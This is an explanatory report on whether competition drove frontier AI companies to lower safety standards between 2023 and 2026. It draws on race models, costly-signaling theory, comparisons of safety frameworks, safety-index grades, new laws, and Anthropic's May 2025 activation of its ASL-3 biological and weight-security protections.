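# Safety measures frontier AI companies adopted despite growing competition, 2023–2026

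## The race-to-the-bottom claim and what would count against it

Frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the company's protections, so these companies guard the weights of their best models and sell access to the models instead. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

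Many people expect competition among these companies to lower their safety standards in a race to the bottom. Testing takes time and protections irritate customers, so a company that accepts these drawbacks alone may lose ground to one that doesn't. If every company reasons this way, all of them end up with lower standards than any of them wanted. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a version of this claim from OpenAI's Charter, which expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an assessment of several AI governance schemes, treats the decline as already under way, on the grounds that when one lab weakens its standards, the market rewards others for following.

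Yet the leading companies added safety measures between 2023 and 2026. Whether that is evidence against the claim depends on what the claim predicts, which is easiest to see in a small mathematical model.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow a team down. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

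Each team's capability is drawn at random from between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill and resources matter much more than cutting corners on safety. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's perfectly safe AI as no better than a disaster.

Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both start at complete safety, with even odds of winning. If one team trims its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 percent. A win is worth about 1, so the team gains roughly 0.01. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry a 1 percent risk of disaster, so it loses 0.005. The trim is a net gain, and the rival has the same incentive. As safety falls, winning becomes worth less because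 more wins end in disaster. At *s* = 0.5, the next trim gains 0.01 × 0.5 and loses the same amount, so both teams stop. This is a Nash equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing its safety alone. For *n* teams, the formula is *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

Each team still wins half the time, as it would at complete safety, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50 percent, which halves the race's expected value to each team from 0.5 to 0.25. With five teams, safety drops to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 percent. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, neither team benefits from reducing safety at all, and the risk disappears.

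Surprisingly, disaster is more likely when the teams can see each other's capabilities. The leader's safety level then equals its lead divided by *e*, because if it were any higher, the runner-up would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. At *e* = 1, a team with a lead of 0.1 has a safety level of only 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster. Averaged over all the leads that could arise by chance, the risk with two teams is two thirds.

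The model has one finish line and one decision per team, and it leaves out customers, courts and regulators. It also covers only safety measures that slow a team down, which matters when testing the claim against real companies. A precaution that slows nobody down is not part of *c* − *s*, and even the most ruthless team might adopt it, so a long list of such precautions would not be evidence against the claim.

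Second, the model compares racing with cooperation and does not address trends. A company could add protections every year and still fall short of what it would choose without rivals, particularly if its models grow dangerous faster than its protections improve. The bold claim, that standards fall as competition intensifies, is fairly easy to check, but the modest claim, that standards are lower than they would be without rivalry, is much harder because nobody can observe the world without rivalry. New safety measures could refute the bold claim and still leave much of the modest one intact. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) tries to quantify the modest claim with a calibrated model of competing labs. In that model, removing the contest between labs closes more than ninety percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and coordinating, but the share depends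 on assumed inputs, including how fast racing labs go and how large the prize is.

### Why standards might hold

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market first, and they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that this is most likely because unsafe products cost an established industry money, which limits how far competition can lower safety. Customers who can tell that a product is dangerous pay less for it or go elsewhere. Liability law makes the firm pay for the damage, regulators fine it or keep the product off the market, and a firm that expects to deal with the same people for years has a reputation to protect.

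Askell and colleagues thought all of these were weaker for AI. Customers can't inspect a neural network for safety, and often its developers can't measure the risk either. Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, but a catastrophe could cause more damage than any company or insurer could cover, mostly to people who never bought the product. Regulators need technical knowledge that is hard to get, and companies can relocate. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that their pessimism assumes being first brings at least a moderate advantage, while in many markets latecomers do better. Some of the gaps they listed have lasted. In May 2026 the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) was still asking legislators to settle who is liable for AI misuse, and urging governments to support AI insurance and use their own purchasing to reward safe systems.

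Concern for its reputation deters a company from skipping safety precautions only if people might find out. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes this in a race model, where a team that skips precautions has some probability of being exposed. If it is exposed, customers refuse its products and it earns nothing from them. The more likely exposure is, the less a team can expect to gain from skipping precautions.

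The opposite idea is a "race to the top", in which one company visibly raises its standards and its rivals match them so as not to look worse to customers, staff or regulators. Anthropic has said it hopes its own safety policy will have this effect. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes a similar positive feedback loop, in which credible signs of good conduct make it easier for others to behave well. Askell and colleagues argue that a company is more likely to keep its standards up if it trusts others to do the same, gains a lot when everyone does, loses little if it turns out to be alone, gains little by cheating, and suffers badly if everyone cheats. Both trust and distrust reinforce themselves, and closely matched front-runners have more to gain by cheating.

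Some experimental evidence suggests that copying a rival can lead to either safer or less safe behaviour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a two-player race. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one, but raised that player's own risk of a setback, up to a ceiling of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players facing the 90 percent ceiling were no more careful than those facing 60, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Players tended to answer an unsafe move with one of their own, and were more likely to switch to safe play after the other player made a safe move. Falling behind also encouraged risk. These results are suggestive at best, because the researchers looked for these patterns after their registered predictions had failed, and because players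 risked only a setback to themselves, while a company risks harm to strangers.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a less gloomy result than the 2013 model by letting two profit-seeking firms adjust their speed continually. A disaster ends both firms' profits. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium; in a middle range, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium; when it is high, only restraint is. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal progress, because a firm that cheats can build a big lead before its rival reacts. In the 2013 model, teams choose only once, so seeing that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut safety. Companies that release one AI model after another look more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, and for them there is a case for openness that is absent from the 2013 model.

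### Competition from 2023 to 2026

Competitive pressure grew over these years. Seven companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023, and eight more had joined by September, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). That is only a rough count of the companies that mattered, but the field was already getting crowded. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* describes how, by June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had together lost tens of billions of dollars building leading models that open competitors, mainly Chinese, soon turned into a commodity. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote that a new model earns good margins for a few months and that each week of delay cuts into that period. PitchBook (2026) reported that Meta was pricing its Muse Spark model near or below cost in the third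 quarter of 2026. PitchBook also calculated that, counting the human time wasted on failures, the cheapest model cost $5.83 per completed business task, while the much pricier Claude Opus 4.8 cost $2.56. A company can therefore charge more by staying ahead, so delays lose it money. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cited competition in 2026 when he explained why the company had loosened its own policy, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as The Next Web reports.

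### Costly signals and cheap talk

Any company can announce at no cost that safety comes first, so the announcement doesn't help outsiders tell careful companies from careless ones. Economists and political scientists call this cheap talk. A costly signal is an action that shows intent because a company without that intent would not find it worth the cost. *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the idea to AI using four kinds of cost. These come from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which classifies costs by whether the sender pays now or later and whether the amount depends on the sender's later actions.

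| Kind of cost | When the company pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: it pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building a large testing facility |
| Installment costs | Later, often over years | No | Verifying systems continually |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: following through earns some of it back | Investing in models that people can interpret |

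Most real measures combine these kinds of cost. A company that publishes a testing policy ties its hands, and paying staff to run the tests is an installment cost for as long as the policy lasts. The size of the cost matters too. When Quek showed 1,707 American adults a fictional threat of war, sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made it more believable than a costless threat only when they were large. Reducible costs did so even when small.

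The CSET report's example of a costly signal was Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released something similar. The report classed this as an installment cost because the company gave up future revenue. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* recounts that the report praised this decision while criticizing the rush that ChatGPT may have started. Helen Toner, one of the report's co-authors, sat on OpenAI's board at the time. She said the comparison enraged the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Fortune (2024); OpenAI did not comment on her account. If she is right, at least one company valued a reputation for safety.

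Signals can also become less reliable over time. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, give two reasons: the sender's intentions may change, and the gains from breaking a promise may outgrow the penalty. They were writing about governments, but a company whose leadership changes and whose revenue multiplies has both problems, and may have less reason in 2026 to keep a promise it made in 2023.

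Stratechery argues that Anthropic's safety justifications are part of its commercial strength. A precaution that pays for itself reveals little about a company's motives, but it would still count against the race-to-the-bottom claim, because it would mean that the market rewards safety. The strongest evidence against the claim would be a measure that a company adopts at a real loss of speed or money, without being forced to by law or rivals, and keeps when others don't follow.

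Cost alone cannot settle whether a measure is worth having, so each one in the following sections also faces three questions.

- **Can outsiders check it?** The July 2023 White House commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier of the day, so an outsider had to establish that a model fell under them before asking whether the company had kept its word.
- **Can the company quietly undo it?** Rewriting a published policy leaves a trail for anyone who kept the old version. Loosening an internal filter may leave none.
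- **Does it reduce the harm it names?** This takes evidence about attackers, accidents or users, and the company's spending is no substitute for it.

An easy measure can do well on the last question. Requiring two employees to approve any copying of model weights takes minutes and could stop a thief who has stolen one password. Easy measures also spread readily because a company that adopts one alone loses almost nothing, so their spread is weak evidence of whether companies will make sacrifices under pressure. A company can also give up revenue for a measure that fails completely. If it withholds a model to keep a dangerous skill out of circulation, but an open-weight model with the same skill is already available, the people it was worried about can download that one.

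## How published safety frameworks work and how they spread

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example that September. Like other promises that limit a company's future choices, a framework is easy to publish. Keeping it becomes hard mainly if a model turns out to be dangerous and the company must spend money or delay a release. A company with a vague framework may never have to do either, because nobody can tell when it has broken its promise.

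### From a dangerous capability to a release decision

Most frameworks consist of if-then rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025, most of which follow much the same steps.

A company begins with a threat model, which is a plausible way for its AI to lead to a catastrophe. The most common threat models involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. For each, the company sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the AI requires stronger protections than the company normally uses.

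Then the company tests the model, usually before release and often during training and after release too. Testers have to draw out everything the model can do, because determined attackers will try to do the same. They may give the model extra tools, or use a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. When Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk, it ran trials to see how much the model helped novices. It also measured how well the model could automate acquiring a pathogen and how well it answered a public set of biology questions.

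If the model reaches the threshold, the company applies the matching protections. Some guard the weights against theft. Others limit what users can get out of the model, for example by filtering its answers or admitting only vetted customers.

The last step is deciding whether to release the model. As of May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model that was far enough below the next threshold. The company could also release a model that had crossed the threshold if it had put the stronger protections in place and checked that the model didn't need even stronger ones. Anthropic first activated these protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), that same month.

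By METR's count, only six of the twelve frameworks include all nine elements it looked for: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates. Three of the twelve have no capability thresholds, and four set no conditions for halting development.

### One biological threshold in three frameworks

The rules for biological weapons show how much room the common structure leaves. These are the thresholds that triggered stronger protections at the three leading companies in December 2025:

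| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Chemical, biological | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear |
| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Novices with basic relevant training | Actors with low to medium resources |
| How much help | Significant help to make or obtain a weapon and use it | Meaningful help to create a known threat | Enough to add severe expected harm in reference scenarios |
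| Compared with | No baseline in the threshold itself | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| Next threshold | Substantial help to a state weapons program | An expert can create a dangerous new threat, or the AI can do all the lab work alone | None |

The baseline matters a great deal when companies compete. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, so a rival's release has no effect on whether its own models cross the threshold. The same is true of Google DeepMind's baseline. Anthropic's threshold has no explicit baseline, but its ASL-3 protections are meant to stop people from getting information that greatly helps them "relative to other available tools". Those tools improve every year, and when a baseline moves with them, each company's releases can raise the level of danger that the next company treats as normal. Rivals can also matter after a model crosses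 a threshold. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who graded all twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that all three companies leave themselves room to consider competitors when they decide on safeguards or release.

Anthropic's threshold also covers more of the attack, so a model that was good at lab work but useless for spreading a pathogen might cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Anthropic's.

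None of the three companies has published a number for how much help from a model counts as "significant" or "meaningful", so their own staff have to decide. For example, they would have to judge whether the help is enough if novices complete 40 percent of the steps toward a dangerous virus with a model and 25 percent without it. OpenAI does define the severe harm it wants to prevent, as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Stelling and colleagues found no such definition at Google DeepMind. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's biological threshold mentioned dual-use scientific protocols and self-replicating agents, but the company replaced these with the less specific "reference scenarios".

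The companies also differ in what they promise to do next. OpenAI won't release a model that crosses its threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it requires suitable security during development. At its next threshold, called Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misuse during development. Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for the model's weights, using a scale from the think tank RAND, but says only that it "may" apply the protections against misuse that it lists.

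These rules keep changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists five new versions of Anthropic's framework in 2026. The first, a rewrite in February, withdrew the company's commitment to pause unilaterally.

### From one company to twelve

Anthropic's first framework dates from 19 September 2023, according to the entry *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by the time governments and companies met at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024.

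At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, Britain and South Korea persuaded sixteen companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and promised, in the words of the UK Government, "to not develop or deploy AI models if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". Four more companies had signed by February 2025, according to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

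The pledge seems to have worked quickly. There were three detailed frameworks in August 2024, and METR (2025) counted twelve in March 2025. The new ones came from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. The total was still twelve in December 2025 and in a revision of the Stelling study from February 2026 or later.

That leaves eight of the twenty signatories. IBM summarized its existing AI governance, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the six that had published nothing:

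- 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, all from China
- Inflection AI, from the United States
- Mistral, from France
- the Technology Innovation Institute, from the United Arab Emirates

Two of these, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had no published framework on 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) stopped collecting evidence. The index does not cover the other four. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, never signed at Seoul and have no published framework either.

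The first three companies published their frameworks before the Seoul pledge, which fits the idea of a race to the top, but governments were already seeking safety promises, as the White House commitments of July 2023 show. It's even harder to credit rivalry for the other nine, since they published after promising governments that they would. A framework costs little to write, so the growing count is better evidence that public promises influence companies than that companies are willing to lose money. That influence was limited, since nearly a third of the signatories published nothing.

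### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research group SaferAI, assessed what the twelve frameworks committed companies to. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0 percent, if the company didn't mention the subject, to 100 percent. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

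Anthropic came first with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. G42 scored 24, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18.

These scores are low partly because the standard is high. Airlines and nuclear plants have had decades to work out their procedures, and Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational. A fairer comparison may be with what AI companies already do. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

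Governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, has the most room for improvement. The best existing provisions combined would score 75 percent, but the median score is 20 percent. OpenAI has a board committee that can reverse management's decisions, Anthropic has an executive responsible for its framework, and G42 promises a yearly external audit. Other companies could copy all three. Good ways to decide how much risk is acceptable and to measure it would be harder to copy, because even the best existing provisions on risk analysis score only 39 percent.

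The frameworks are weakest on dangers nobody has identified yet. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for looking for unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored no more than 10 percent. OpenAI's first framework included a team effort to find new categories of risk, but its current one has no equivalent. Scores for protections against losing control of an AI were little better, with a median of 6 percent. No company came close to specifying how well its safeguards must work, for instance by setting a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

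Outsiders would struggle to check most of this. Seven of the twelve companies did not mention internal audits in their frameworks. Anthropic promises an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether those procedures keep people safe. All twelve companies scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

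The ranking needs some care, partly because SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third. Companies outside the leading five also earned the top mark on 16 of the 65 criteria, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that ambitious promises may come more easily to companies that face less pressure to carry them out. If so, some of the best provisions are close to empty promises, because a company whose models are far from a threshold can promise almost anything about what it will do once they cross it.

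The study also graded companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a company could get credit for commitments it didn't keep. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had committed to sharing test results but released its Grok 4 model without a safety report. Conversely, a careful company that publishes little would score worse than it deserves.

Companies can easily undo these promises, and they don't always explain why they do. In August 2025 xAI changed many of its commitments from "would" to "may", and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind removed the names of the three internal councils that oversaw its framework. Neither company published its reasons, and outsiders noticed the changes only by comparing the old and new texts. Anthropic explained its February 2026 rewrite at length.

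### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, grades companies more broadly. Its index covers topics from testing to whistleblower policies. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The Institute hopes to offset the commercial pressure on safety by creating "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

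The table shows three of the index's four editions. The grades for 2024 come from an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Cumming (2025) reports in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that the winter edition appeared on 2 December 2025 and covered eight companies.

| Company | 2024 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Safety framework, summer 2026 |
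|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D+ or lower | D | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No grade | D− | D− | D− |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No grade | D | F | F |
| Mistral | No grade | No grade | F | F |

The leading companies' grades improved between 2024 and the end of 2025. In the next edition, four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose. A lower grade doesn't prove that a company's conduct got worse, because the Institute had added indicators for safety incidents and military use, and OpenAI missed another C+ by 0.02 points.

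The reviewers' complaints about frameworks closely match those of Stelling and colleagues, though the two groups used different methods. Thresholds are rarely numerical, and independent oversight is weak. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the internal group that advises it on safety. The reviewers found nothing at xAI that connects a breached threshold to a decision about release. They also criticized the four leading companies for weakening their promises to pause.

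Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the reviewers are prominent voices on the dangers of advanced AI. Mistral objected that the index penalizes open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. This objection is reasonable for some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral never published the framework it promised at Seoul.

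There are signs that companies care about their grades. Five of the nine answered the Institute's questionnaire in 2026. The Institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that there had been little or no interest at first and that the survey was influencing discussions inside companies, though he is not a neutral source because he heads the project.

### What the law now requires

California turned part of this voluntary system into law when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) calls it the first law in the United States on the safety of frontier models. The law was in force by January 2026, and *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI companies' staff, sets out its requirements.

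California's AI safety law applies its strictest rules to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained, or started training, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that about five to eight companies qualify. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it, or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for any company in this group.

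Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The reporting rule fills a gap, because OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. Independent audits remain voluntary. An earlier draft would have required them from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly.

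The European Union's AI Act reaches more companies than California's law. It imposes safety duties on developers that sell a model in the EU after using at least 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's figure. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the law.

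Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework with measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They must also bring in independent evaluators for new frontier models, unless a model is about as safe as an earlier one. They must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days. These duties began in August 2025, with enforcement due to start a year later. Since the framework goes to the AI Office, a signatory such as Mistral could comply without publishing it.

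New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles the California law but requires more detailed frameworks and gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It has no protections for whistleblowers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

All twelve frameworks existed before SB 53 and the European duties took effect, so companies wrote them voluntarily, although some may have seen the rules coming. Later improvements are weaker evidence of goodwill, and the Future of Life Institute links the fuller 2026 versions to approaching legal deadlines. Companies still largely decide how much danger is acceptable and which protections are good enough.

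The California law may even discourage precise commitments, because it penalizes companies for breaking their own frameworks and vague commitments avoid that legal risk. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, with procedures for meeting the Californian and European rules, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues graded the older policy because it was more comprehensive.

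## Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 protections in May 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time. The security measures protect the model weights from theft, and the deployment measures make it harder for customers to use the model to build weapons. Until then, outsiders could only guess how Anthropic would act when a model approached a threshold in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

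### A danger Anthropic could not rule out

The threshold is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and use them. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) adds a baseline for measuring this help. Testers ask how much more attackers with funding and up to a year, but no special expertise, could achieve with full access to the model than with the online resources of 2023. Like OpenAI's 2021 baseline, this one does not change when rivals release stronger models.

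Anthropic's previous top model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was below the threshold for ASL-3 protections but showed some improvement on tasks that stand in for weapons work. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to apply those protections to its next top model even if it hadn't established that the model needed them. It wanted to be ready before the protections became mandatory, and it expected their first version to need fixing.

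Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report for Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, includes these results:

| Test | How Anthropic reads the score | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial: average score with the model divided by score without it | Acceptable up to 2.8, significant extra risk from 5 | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| First virology task | Below the threshold under 50%, above it over 80% | 83% | 55% |
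| Second virology task | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | At the threshold from 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25 percent and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, a ratio of about 2.5. The ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been 1.53.

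Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the 2.8 threshold, but groups this small give only a rough estimate. If the internet group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the ratio would have been 2.86. Anthropic judged the result too close to the threshold to rule out the danger. However, every participant made critical errors, and writing a plan doesn't test whether someone can get the materials or do the lab work.

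The rest of the evidence was just as mixed. Opus 4 exceeded the upper threshold on one of the two virology tasks, which involved designing the steps and lab protocols for obtaining a pathogen. On the weapons questions, it did slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the models over three days and found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

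Anthropic's rule requires the company to show that a model is far enough below the threshold. If it can't, it must "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". If the rule had applied only to models that had crossed the threshold, the evidence on Opus 4 might have left it with the ordinary protections. For example, a 30 percent chance that Opus 4 had crossed would have been too low for Anthropic to declare the model dangerous but far too high to declare it safe, so only the actual rule would have triggered the stronger protections.

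Anthropic (2026) later described a "zone of ambiguity" for biological risk, in which models pass most of the quick tests, but studies realistic enough to determine the risk take so long that stronger models are released before the studies finish.

Anthropic called the activation a precaution. *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, a TIME article by Perrigo, quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying Opus 4 was "close enough that we can't rule it out". Anthropic's own policy also required the precaution, because the company could not release the model under the ordinary protections once it couldn't rule out the danger.

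Anthropic released Sonnet 4 with only the ordinary protections, although the model scored between the two thresholds on both virology tasks, a range that Anthropic says calls for further evaluation. The company relied partly on Deloitte's specialists, who found Sonnet 4 similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and partly on the planning trial. But the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one.

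Anthropic made these decisions internally. One team wrote up the test results and a second team criticized them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decided which protections the model needed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about its policy, received the findings. Outside experts supplied evidence and advice but had no veto under the policy.

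If the required protections were not ready, Anthropic's policy allowed temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those fell short, the company had to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It also had to pause the training of equally capable models until the security was in place. Perrigo reports that Claude was bringing in more than $2 billion a year at the time, and that Anthropic argued the risk of a blocked release gave it a financial reason to finish the protections early. "We really don't want to impact customers," Kaplan said while the work was still going on.

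### Which thieves the security standard covers

The security standard requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic spells out which attackers count:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Activist hackers, criminal hackers and organized cybercrime | State programs that specifically target Anthropic |
| Terrorist organizations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws |
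| Corporate espionage teams | Employees who have access, or can request it, to systems that process the weights |
| State programs that use broad, untargeted techniques | Employees working for a foreign state |
| Employees with no such access | |

Anthropic left out the most capable outside attackers because it expected a model at this level to add little to the harm they could already do. That reasoning is reasonable for the threshold, which concerns beginners, but less convincing for theft, because a government that stole the weights for commercial reasons might later leak them, giving beginners access. Anthropic acknowledged to Perrigo that state attackers could still defeat its security. It aimed to have defenses against them by the time a model needed the next level, ASL-4.

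### More than 100 controls

Anthropic planned its defenses around six kinds of attack. A thief could take over an employee's laptop, tamper with software the company relies on, break into an office, or attack its cloud servers. Once inside, the thief would have to expand that limited access to reach the model weights, then get them out. Anthropic added more than 100 new controls against these attacks, many of which other security-conscious companies also use.

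Two-person authorization makes it harder to reach the weights. An employee who needs them must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

Anthropic protects laptops with an allowlist, which blocks every program that has not been approved. This includes malware that nobody has seen before, which ordinary antivirus software can miss because it blocks only programs it recognizes as harmful. The drawback is that staff have to get approval before installing new software. Anthropic claims only that the allowlist, together with software that monitors its devices, stops less sophisticated malware.

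Anthropic also requires extra reviews for some changes to its most sensitive code, and digital signatures that show who made each change. Claude helps review routine changes, and the company reports that the new rules don't slow its engineers much. Decoys help expose intruders. Cloud companies that host the models must have equivalent protections.

Many of these security measures, including multi-person approval for access to model weights, allowlists, and decoys such as fake weights, were on a non-binding list of plans Anthropic had published in October 2024. Limits on outbound data were not on the list, so in that respect the company did more than it had announced.

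The policy expected 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security. Anthropic reported 5.2 percent, near the bottom of that range, even counting "security-adjacent" roles.

Outsiders can check only part of this. Auditors examined an early design and suggested important improvements, but Anthropic did not publish their findings. The company also hires people to attack its systems, and it holds several security certificates, including ISO 27001, an international standard for information security management. Such certificates show that a company has sound procedures, but not that its weights are safe from a skilled criminal group. Anthropic also planned to reduce "exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so the controls did not yet apply everywhere.

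### Limits on outbound data

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold its model weights, a control it considers more experimental than its others. Because the weights are large, copying them over a slow connection takes a long time.

Anthropic has not published the size of its models or its limits on outbound traffic, so these numbers are only illustrative. If the weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief could copy them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes, perhaps before anyone had read the first alert. If the company capped outbound traffic at 2 megabytes per second, the same copy would take about 11.6 days, and the thief would have to use the whole allowance, which would itself look suspicious. A thief who used only a tenth of it to stay hidden would need almost four months.

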